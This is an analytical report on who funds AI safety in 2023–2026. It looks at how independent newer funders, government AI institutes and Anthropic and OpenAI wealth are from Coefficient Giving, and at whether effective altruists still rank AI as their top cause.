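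The same round shows that people can also have reason to fear an independent funder. Manifund quotes Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that administers SFF's grants, admitting that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and a backlash from some evaluators. The company had declined to process some grants that evaluators recommended, saying it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence or to support work likely to inflame public discussion of AI.

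In October, SFF withdrew a recommendation for one alignment researcher over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders refused to pay the remainder, though the researcher kept an earlier Speculation Grant. SFF may have had good grounds, and most donors would refuse to fund someone at some point. But critics of Open Philanthropy worried that people who depend on grants are careful about what they say. Researchers can also apply to a second large funder, but if it reads their public statements too, they have more reason to be careful.

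### Schmidt Sciences

Effective altruism's ranking of causes probably did not lead Schmidt Sciences to fund AI safety. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund the organisation to support several areas of science, mostly through academic research. Its AI work focuses more on useful applications and on making AI more capable than on safety. Someone who thought AI was the world's most pressing danger would be unlikely to divide the money that way.

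Schmidt Sciences is good evidence that safety research can attract donors who never accepted effective altruism's cause ranking. But its 27 AI safety grants in 2025 came to only about $10 million. Even if it doubles that in 2026, it will provide only about 2% of what funders other than Coefficient Giving may give.

Its advisers have closer ties to the existing field than its funding does. The safety programme's board includes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, and JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, is also on the board. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

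Few people know enough about AI safety to judge technical proposals, so some overlap between funders' reviewers is almost unavoidable. Cotra might review a proposal for Schmidt that she had already found unconvincing at Open Philanthropy. But an adviser on a panel has less power than a programme officer, and Schmidt's preference for university research gives academics a way to get funding without going through effective altruist organisations.

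The money isn't independent of the AI industry. Schmidt's fortune comes largely from Google, which builds some of the most advanced models. In 2026 the foundation also ran a joint funding call, worth up to $10 million in total, on the safety of interacting AI agents. Its partners were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### Funds that give other people's money

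Several of the largest new sums come from organisations that collect money from many donors or advise them on where to give it. Many of those donors are anonymous, so the organisations' independence is harder to judge.

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises donors who give at least $1 million a year. Its staff recommend grants, but the client usually makes the final decision. Longview therefore brings in money from outside Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, but the staff advising its clients have roots in effective altruism. SFF, a supposedly separate funder, also helped pay Longview's general costs, recommending $522,000 for them in 2024.

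A client who was already worried about AI before coming to Longview would be quite independent of the effective altruism movement, while one who came with an open mind and left with an AI portfolio would show effective altruists' ranking of causes spreading to new donors. Outsiders cannot tell these clients apart. Longview could do more than any other organisation on Manifund's list to settle the matter by publishing which causes its clients preferred when they arrived, even without naming them.

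Macroscopic, the Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, also has roots in the movement. One of its four founders, Jonas Vollmer, used to run EA Funds, a platform through which effective altruists pool their donations. But Macroscopic has distinctive priorities. It works on the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them, and AI misuse, and it also funds animal welfare. Good Ventures refused to fund research on digital minds for more than a year, so Macroscopic's standing interest in the subject gave researchers an alternative. Macroscopic also invests for profit and does not seek donations.

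Astralis Foundation has the strictest published rule on who can fund it. It accepts no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors in several countries and says that none dominates. The rule addresses a suspicion that Tallinn and Schmidt face because both have owned shares in companies that build AI. It does not by itself exclude donors who also take Coefficient Giving's advice.

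Astralis's grants overlap with those of other funders. In 2025, SFF also supported two of Astralis's named grantees, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) announced a joint call with Macroscopic, worth around $10 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Such cooperation saves applicants time, but it also means that funders listed separately sometimes make a single decision together.

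Jan Beckers, a German technology investor listed as a supporter on Astralis's website, started a separate fund in September 2026 through his Global Technology Risk Foundation. He committed €50 million over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year. The foundation has made grants since 2023, including to Apollo Research, which SFF also supported in 2024.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund depends heavily on one person's judgement. Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started it in 2023. It has raised more than $30 million from several donors and made more than 150 grants with roughly one full-time employee. Zhang's background is unusual for the field, and Open Philanthropy credited the fund with supporting technical work that Open Philanthropy had been slow to back. This is decent evidence that Zhang makes his own decisions.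 The source of the money is less clear because there is no published list of donors.

Lightcone Commons has the most unusual mix of funders. When Oliver Habryka announced it in July 2026, he expected Tallinn to give $10 million to its first round if others matched it. He also expected contributions from Moskovitz and several smaller funders. Two of the smaller funders had themselves received money from larger ones: the Long-Term Future Fund from Open Philanthropy, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund from SFF.

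The funding depends heavily on the older donors. However, the evaluators include Yudkowsky, who thinks Open Philanthropy did great harm, and Habryka, who lost its support. Moskovitz is letting two of his fiercest critics help decide how to spend his money, which tracing the funding alone would not show.

| Funder | Whose money | Who chooses grants | Closest tie to Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
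| SFF | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Changing panels, with the funders able to overrule them | Moskovitz supplied 46% of the 2026 main round |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Staff, with outside advisers | Cotra advises its safety programme |
| Longview | Its clients | Staff recommend and clients decide | Shared roots in effective altruism |
| Macroscopic | Its own funds | Staff | Shared roots in effective altruism |
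| Astralis | More than a dozen donors | Staff | Some of the same grantees as SFF |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | Mainly Zhang | Open Philanthropy praised its work |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Evaluators, including critics of Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz contributed to its first round |

None of these ties shows that Coefficient Giving controls another funder's grants. An applicant it rejects can try elsewhere and may get a different answer, as the cases of MIRI and Lightcone suggest. But the seven funders do not represent seven new judgements that AI deserves money. SFF and Macroscopic date from 2019, Longview from 2018, and Tallinn's giving is older still, so these funders did not choose AI from a neutral list of problems in 2023.

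This limits what we can infer about AI's ranking from their growth. If funders who had long cared about AI became richer or found more clients, AI would keep its place whether or not Open Philanthropy's money had put it there. Independent money is therefore a poor test of whether grantees would have chosen AI anyway, though it is still a fair test of whether they speak more freely.

### One grantee with five backers

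Diversified funding should have made organisations like FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, more independent. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for the commitments FAR.AI secured in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum supports. The announcement links this variety of funders to FAR.AI's resilience and research independence.

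The list looks less varied once shared donors are taken into account. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the launch of CSET in 2019 with a $55 million grant. The AI Safety Fund's initial money came from four AI companies and from philanthropists including Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. Coefficient Giving's donors, Tallinn and Schmidt have therefore each funded two of the five organizations on the list.

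FAR.AI did not publish how much each supporter gave, but Coefficient Giving very probably supplied most of the $30 million, unless CSET gave an exceptionally large amount. SFF recommended $919,000, about 3% of the total, and $719,000 of that was a pledge to match other people's donations. Schmidt Sciences' 27 safety grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000. The AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million for all its grantees.

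FAR.AI could survive losing any of its smaller backers, and their approval may reassure staff that its work has value outside one funder's worldview. But if Coefficient Giving left, the smaller backers could not pay for FAR.AI's planned team of more than 30 researchers.

SFF's matching pledges are meant to address this. In 2025 they made up $9.7 million of its $34.3 million in recommendations. An organisation that accepted a pledge got a boost in the evaluation, but had to raise outside donations before it could collect the money. This gives grantees a reason to look for new supporters, but a much weaker one if an existing supporter is the easiest to find.

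### The British and American institutes

Governments would be the most convincing new funders if they had concluded by themselves that AI was dangerous. But industrial ambition was at least as prominent as concern about AI's dangers in the £100 million taskforce that Britain announced in April 2023. Its aims included building national expertise in large AI models and encouraging people to adopt them safely, and ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines.

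The emphasis changed quickly. In June 2023, the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. He had published an essay that spring calling for companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's main job was to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

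In February 2025 Britain's new Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute followed a similar path with much less money. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration dropped "safety" from the name, and in the centre's remit it stressed national security, voluntary work with companies and the assessment of foreign rivals' systems.

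CAISI now also works with AI Forge, a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The programme offers American universities about $1.5 million each for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI systems. This research could easily appeal to an effective altruist worried about human extinction, but DARPA has its own reasons for wanting systems that do what their operators intend.

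Neither government compared AI with other effective altruist causes. Governments divide money among departments with different duties, so a minister can fund an AI institute without taking money from malaria nets. Britain spent about £15 billion on foreign aid in 2023, more than a quarter of it on refugees at home. If budgets revealed how governments rank causes, Britain's would have ranked global poverty far above AI safety. Its £100 million for AI safety is evidence that officials thought AI risk deserved some attention, but not that they ranked it first.

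Public money can still affect how effective altruists rank AI by making it less neglected. It also pays researchers, who then don't depend on Coefficient Giving.

That separation is weaker in grant programmes. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in 2025, funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It is a pooled fund of more than £27 million rather than purely government spending. Its named backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, the grantmaker and incubator Halcyon Futures, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. According to Manifund, nobody has published how much each contributed.

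Part of an Alignment Project grant may thus come from a company whose models the research might criticise. Coefficient Giving isn't among the backers that Manifund names, which makes the project a useful alternative for people who distrust that funder. Adding the full £27 million to a total for government funding will count some of the private funders' money twice.

### Whether Open Philanthropy's network helped build the institutes

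The British and American institutes both had early staff or advisers whom Open Philanthropy had supported. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy on AI in its early years, and it had funded the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. He joined the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

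Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, more than $15 million in 2023 for work that included AI. RAND advised the White House on the executive order that the president signed just before the institute's launch. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was previously the founding director of CSET.

Between 2018 and 2020, according to Kahn, Tallinn gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 for safety research to Faculty, a London AI company in which he owned shares. Faculty had several government contracts at the time and later worked for the British institute.

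These links show that the two governments did not discover AI risk entirely by themselves. Grants had paid for years of research and training, so when ministers wanted experts at short notice, many of the available people had worked or trained at organisations that Open Philanthropy supported. Its money probably affected which dangers the institutes studied first and how they tested for them.

The links are much weaker evidence that the institutes exist because of the network. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject within months of its release. The other members of the taskforce's board included Yoshua Bengio, whose standing came from his own research, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who had reasons to care about AI regardless of any foundation.

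The politicians who created both institutes lost power within fifteen months, and their successors could have closed them. The Trump administration was openly hostile to the language of AI safety. Both new governments renamed their institutes and narrowed the work towards security, but kept testing advanced models. They apparently wanted that work for their own purposes, regardless of how effective altruists ranked it.

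## Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

The biggest new source of money for AI safety may be shares in the companies that build AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its seven founders and its staff had promised to give away shares worth about $250 billion at the listing price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. But by late November very little of the Anthropic money had reached charities, and most of the donors had not said what they would support.

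These donors look like a better test of the critics' charge than most of the new foundations, because they don't need Open Philanthropy's money and they know AI firsthand. But many come from the effective altruist movement's social circle, and their fortunes depend on the technology they would be trying to make safe.

### How Anthropic shares become donations

Anthropic announced its own scheme, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, in October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It has put 846.8 million shares into the fund, or 5% of the company, worth $70 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. The board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the listing price, which would allow the first addition at about $124.50 a share.

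The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares. It chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. It has not announced a date for the first grant.

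The founders can't enlarge the fund by themselves. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders' special share gives them a majority of the vote for the other three.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a separate scheme, in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matches, at $95 a share. If both figures are right, longer-serving staff pledged about $15 billion and newer staff about $8 billion. With matches, longer-serving staff would account for $60 billion of the $76 billion total, or nearly 80%. If the matches go to the causes that employees choose, people who joined Anthropic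 early will have far more influence over where the money goes than their share of the workforce suggests.

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder's fortune, which would have made the pledges worth about $21 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued them at $112 billion at the listing price. Their value could fall just as quickly if the share price drops.

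| Route | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but to a company it owns | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | About $20bn | Probably binding, at least in part | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matches | About $46bn | Written into the company's plan documents | Mostly from spring 2027 |
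| Founders' pledges | $112bn | Revocable | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders' pledges are the largest and the least secure. Canelakes found that Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing for the listing, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Effective altruists who have discussed the employees' pledges online tend to think many are legally binding, although one who said so asked for confirmation. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for the company's giving.

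People who study philanthropy disagree about how far to trust such promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian whom Pollard interviewed, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors feel more urgency. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders and staff to follow through eventually.

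### Pledged, transferred and spent

Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, until about mid-May 2027. The wait could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Until the wait ends, many employees also cannot give away most of their shares. The founders must wait up to 365 days, though some of their shares become eligible for release after about 180 days.

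Charities may have to wait for money even after employees give their shares away. Many employees will use a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that holds the gift until the donor recommends where it should go. The donor gets any tax deduction when the shares enter the account and can't take them back afterward. But the law doesn't require the account to pay out a minimum each year, so the gift can stay there for a decade.

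It is uncertain how serious this delay will be. In *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe notes that donor-advised funds pay out 20–25% a year on average, against 5–9% for foundations. But more than a third of donor-advised fund accounts make no grants in a given year. Anthropic's staff also have an unusual reason to wait. In March, Transformer reported that would-be buyers of the company's shares were struggling to find employees willing to sell, because many employees thought the company was worth more than its valuation. Holding shares that double in value would let a donor give twice as much, though expecting dangerous AI within a few years is an equally strong reason to give soon.

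Very little of the money has reached charities. According to a March 2026 estimate on LessWrong, based partly on private information, employees' donor-advised funds would get about $250 million in cash from that winter's share sale. This is a sizeable sum for AI safety, but less than half a percent of what employees' pledges and matches were worth at the listing.

Anthropic has given or promised money separately from the fund. It pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups helping homeless people and a toy drive. It committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

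The eventual effect on AI safety could still be very large. Suppose employees' donations and the company's matches total $66 billion, their value at the listing, donor-advised funds pay out a tenth of that each year, and a fifth of those grants go to AI safety. AI safety would then receive about $1.3 billion a year, more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. This calculation leaves out the founders and the Public Benefit Fund. Coefficient's share of the field could therefore fall much further from 2027 onward, but events before then cannot show how AI fares without Coefficient's money.

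### What these donors want to fund

Nobody has published a survey of the causes that Anthropic's staff favour. The most detailed public estimates are guesses in the LessWrong posts. The March post estimated that about a tenth of the company's value would go to longtermist causes, which include AI safety. Its author warned that the post had not been fact-checked and that the underlying numbers might be totally wrong.

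A later post on the forum, from before the listing, broke the sum down:

- Founders own about 10% of Anthropic and will spend 17% of their holdings on good AI safety work.
- Staff own about 24%, have pledged 65% of it, and will donate 14% of it well.
- Investors own about 66%. Philanthropists who care about AI safety hold 5% of that and will spend 70% of their part well.

Multiplying these figures gives a little over 7% of the company. Since founders have pledged 80% of their holdings and staff supposedly 65%, the figures imply that about a fifth of the pledged money would go to AI safety work the author approves of. The total going to AI safety could be higher, because other donors might count research the author considers useless.

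One of the inputs also looks wrong. If staff own 24% of Anthropic and have pledged 65% of that, they have pledged almost 16% of the company. By TechCrunch's figures, they have pledged a little over 1%, or between 4% and 5% with the company's matches. The post may count gifts that staff intend to make outside the matching scheme. If it doesn't, it overstates their contribution by a factor of three or more. The guess of a fifth can serve as a rough illustration of how donors might divide their money, but the total of 7% deserves little confidence.

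The donors' personal histories suggest that effective altruism will influence some of the giving. Transformer found that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, co-founder Jack Clark and philosopher Amanda Askell had publicly pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Ben Mann, another co-founder, wrote a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who now also works there. She and her brother Dario have since distanced themselves from the movement.

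These connections don't all point towards AI safety. Dario Amodei wrote a guest post about his donations for GiveWell's blog in 2010, five years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant. His co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that when both were doctoral students, they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. People with that background might easily give to malaria charities, and they will if they let GiveWell decide, because its top charities work on health in poor countries.

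Global health organisations are preparing for that possibility. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply many more of the mobile phones that recipients need. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Critics accuse Coefficient Giving of pushing AI, but it responded to the prospect of money from AI companies partly by spending more on global health.

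Animal charities also hope for donations from AI company employees. Erin Woo of The Information reports that philanthropies are already talking to potential donors at AI companies, and that groups working on neglected causes such as shrimp welfare may benefit from AI researchers' ties to effective altruism. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. As a fundraiser, he has reason to be optimistic, and a couple of employees is a small sample.

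Other gifts may have nothing to do with effective altruism. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. Anthropic said its Public Benefit Fund might address problems such as workers losing out from AI. These are early signs from a few people, but they make it unsafe to assume that the whole $250 billion will go to AI safety, or even to effective altruist causes.

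Donors' choice of adviser may matter as much as their own opinions. Someone who works long hours at an AI company has little time to compare charities. Coefficient Giving invites donors who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. According to Manifund, it named a managing director on 30 October to expand its advice to major philanthropists. If many employees accept that advice, Coefficient will gain influence over grants even as it provides a smaller share of the money.

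### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's wealth reaches charity mainly through the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company. That stake was worth roughly $220 billion at OpenAI's valuation earlier in 2026. The foundation's three priority programmes are life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. It is developing a fourth area of work on AI's economic effects.

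"AI resilience" covers the safety of AI models, as well as defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, and AI's effects on young people. Only the work on model safety overlaps fully with the research that effective altruists have long supported, though many of them also fund biosecurity.

The foundation has announced more funding than its published grants account for. In June it said it would soon announce its AI resilience grants, worth $130 million or more, but it had not named the recipients by 1 November. Manifund, citing Inside Philanthropy, reports that by late September the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation measures progress towards its goal of $1 billion in a year by approved agreements, not payments. If the $130 million is part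 of the $815 million, AI resilience makes up about a sixth of the commitments, and research on model safety a smaller share.

Understaffing could explain part of the delay. Manifund could find only three publicly named people on the resilience team, which was still advertising for someone to handle model safety grants. Researchers can't apply for that money. Until the foundation lists its grantees, outsiders can't tell whether it supports groups that Coefficient Giving doesn't, or any critics of OpenAI.

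The foundation is financially independent of Moskovitz and Tuna but closely tied to the AI industry. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its resilience programme, and its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value. The life sciences programme is linked to the older network through its leader, Jacob Trefethen, who came from Coefficient Giving. These priorities also suggest that wealth from AI does not necessarily lead a donor to put AI safety first.

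### Knowledge, career choice and financial interest

If a large part of Anthropic's money does go to AI safety, one explanation would be that its staff understand the technology. They train the models, see results before the public does and may find faults that outsiders can't. Their concern would then be evidence for AI's high rank, and Open Philanthropy would have had little to do with it. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry. He trusts their knowledge of it more than their knowledge of distant poverty.

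Career choice could produce the same pattern even if employees learned nothing on the job. Anthropic presents itself as concerned with safety, so it attracts people who already worry about AI. If they later donate to AI safety, their money is new, but they are acting on a belief they held before they joined, perhaps formed at a course or conference that Open Philanthropy paid for.

Comparing companies helps separate the two explanations. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also build advanced AI, so if concern came from knowledge of AI, they should be similarly concerned. Yet Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from those four companies combined. Selective hiring and friendship can explain this gap more easily than knowledge of AI can. The comparison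 is limited, because people can fear AI without attending effective altruism conferences, and three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters who may have come to hire.

A comparison among Anthropic's employees would be more useful. The company employed about 5,300 people by November 2026, many of whom joined after ChatGPT had made AI a lucrative career. If working on advanced models persuades people that AI is the most pressing problem, recent recruits with no earlier interest in effective altruism should shift their giving towards AI safety as they gain experience. They should continue to favour other causes if the pattern exists because people already concerned about AI chose to work in the field. Donations over the next few years could show which explanation is right, provided that employees disclose when they joined and what they funded.

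Financial interest does much less to explain AI's rank than to explain which AI safety projects these donors might avoid. Anthropic's staff do not obviously profit when effective altruists call AI a greater danger than malaria, and a frightened public might demand laws that cut the value of their shares. A self-interested employee could just as well play the danger down. The company may gain something from a reputation for taking the risks seriously, but donations for bed nets would also improve its reputation.

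### Research that suits the company

Critics worry that Anthropic's shareholders will fund technical research but not people who want to restrict AI companies. Shareholders can fund better ways to test or control models without giving up any growth, but a successful campaign to halt the development of more powerful models could destroy much of the wealth behind their donations. Transformer judged that PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were unlikely to receive much of the money.

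This can happen without any donor being cynical. Most people who thought building advanced AI was indefensible would have refused to work at Anthropic or left. Those who stayed tend to believe that a careful company can make the technology safe, and will sincerely prefer research based on that belief. Karnofsky, for example, has argued for helping companies adopt measures that reduce risk without slowing them down. He may be right that companies will adopt such measures more readily, but a shareholder has an obvious reason to find the argument attractive.

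Pledging shares to donor-advised funds also favours research and education over political work, even if the donor wants strict laws. These funds can't pay for political campaigns, and the charities they support can do only limited lobbying. This makes it hard to infer donors' motives from their grants. How employees spend their own cash is better evidence, because they can spend it on politics.

By March 2026, employees had already given $401,250 to support four candidates, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom Transformer describes as champions of AI safety. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is a much larger sum. Anthropic has also said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and that it would expect to do so if its rivals verifiably did the same.

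These are counterexamples to the claim that people with AI wealth oppose all restrictions. They do not fully answer the critics, who can reply that Anthropic supports rules it could accept and would itself pause only under an agreement that doesn't exist. Grants to groups that want Anthropic itself to stop would be stronger evidence, but none of the known gifts went to such a group.

Other donors could correct the imbalance, but only if they notice it and have enough money to do so. If Anthropic's staff pay for most technical research, people without shares in the company can move their own money to advocacy. Jaan Tallinn already supports speed limits and off-switches through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

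Groups that assess AI companies face a more direct conflict of interest. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from its shareholders.

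Policies on such gifts vary. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from employees of those companies. Refusing the money protects a group's independence from AI companies but leaves it more reliant on older funders such as Coefficient Giving.

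### What Tallinn and Moskovitz hold

The older donors Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, so their money and the new employee donors' money partly come from the same source. A crash in Anthropic's share price could hurt several supposedly independent funders at once.

The size of Tallinn's current stake in Anthropic is unclear, and his fortune doesn't depend on it alone. But he can profit if the company succeeds, and he still funds efforts to restrain its industry, so equity in an AI lab does not always make a donor favour light regulation.

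Pollard reports that a spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. The couple have not named the nonprofit. The transfer answers the charge that they fund AI safety to enrich themselves, but it doesn't show whether the nonprofit still holds the shares or whether the couple's future giving depends on the shares' value.

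Coefficient Giving adopted a clearer rule for newer investments on 22 October 2026. It sometimes buys shares in AI or biosecurity companies because it thinks their work will reduce risk. By default, it and Good Ventures will now donate all of those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Coefficient can then fund work on AI policy without gaining or losing money when a law affects those companies.

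According to Manifund, the malaria charity says Coefficient plans to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, although the shares' future value is still unknown. Grants will remain Coefficient's main way of giving.

The rule removes a financial interest, but not personal ties such as Karnofsky's marriage and job. It also makes Coefficient's priorities harder to infer from its spending, because one payment can finance an AI safety company while the shares go to a malaria charity. Counting the payment under both causes would double the apparent giving, but counting it under only one would leave out its other purpose.

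## Whether AI kept its top ranking

AI stayed first on 80,000 Hours' list throughout 2023–2026, and the organization devoted much more of its effort to AI. Among members of the effective altruism community, AI gained support but has never clearly ranked first. It tied with global health in the latest EA Survey, which opened in December 2024. Nobody seems to have measured members' views since Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding began to fall.

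### What members said

The EA Survey is a questionnaire for people who consider themselves effective altruists. Its main question about causes has barely changed since 2015. Respondents say how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause, choosing one of five answers:

1. It should get no resources.
2. It is not a priority but should get some resources.
3. It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
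4. It should be a near-top priority.
5. It should be the top priority.

People can give several causes the highest rating, so one cause can gain supporters without another losing any.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,033 people rated at least one cause | Global poverty first, with climate change and AI well behind |
| November–December 2022 | About 3,000 | Global poverty and AI highest, biosecurity close behind |
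| December 2023–January 2024 (supplement) | About 600, fewer for some questions | Global health received a larger share of resources than AI |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | AI and global health tied |

AI's exact rank in 2019 depended on the measure. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, climate change received slightly more top-priority ratings than AI, but AI had the higher average rating. Global poverty ranked well above both, with about 62% of respondents calling it a top or near-top priority, while no other cause got above about 49%. When respondents had to choose one broad area, 40.8% chose the long-term future. That figure doesn't measure support for AI alone, because 46% of the people who had given climate change the highest rating also chose the long-term future.

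*EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) compared causes in pairs by how often the same person rated one above the other, with ties counting as half. Global poverty, AI and biosecurity came out almost even. The survey ran in November and December 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Most of AI's rise, whether it came from grants, arguments or earlier technical progress, had therefore happened before ChatGPT could have changed many minds.

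The supplementary survey a year later suggests that ChatGPT did not immediately move AI ahead of global health. Respondents divided up the movement's resources, giving an average of 29.7% to global health, 23.2% to AI, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to other existential risks, 5.1% to wild animals and the rest to other causes. Elsey and Moss estimated that about half of respondents would give global health their largest or joint-largest share, compared with 37% for AI. Dividing a budget is a different task from rating causes one at a time, so these results don't show that AI had slipped since 2022. AI and the other existential risks together received 39.2%, more than global health.

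Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2026) summarises the 2024 survey. AI and global health were each rated a top or near-top priority by about 70% of respondents. Slightly more respondents rated AI a top priority (35%, compared with 30% for global health), but both causes had the same average rating, just below "near-top priority".

Other causes moved in different directions:

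- **Animal welfare** joined the highest-rated group for the first time. It and AI were the only causes whose ratings rose after 2022.
- **Biosecurity** fell a little but stayed near the top. Only 15% called it the top priority, while 47% put it near the top.
- **Climate change** divided people. About 35% rated it a top or near-top priority, and 38% thought it should get few resources or none.
- **Mental health** received the fewest top or near-top ratings, at 19%. It and climate change had their lowest average ratings yet.

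Animal welfare rose, and at least half of respondents still wanted significant resources for every cause on the list. Both findings suggest that AI did not simply displace the other causes.

The 2024 survey also asked people to divide all the movement's resources among broad areas. They gave about 37% to near-term causes that help people, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. The longtermist category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so the 35% covered biosecurity and nuclear war as well as AI. The published averages, including about 10% for other causes, add up to more than 100%, so the two-point gap between the top two areas means little and neither was clearly first.

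### The most engaged members

AI does lead among people closely involved in the movement. In 2022, respondents who described their engagement as "considerable" or "high" rated AI above every other cause on average. Among them, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a cause such as global poverty or mental health. Among less engaged respondents, the shares were 26% and 31%.

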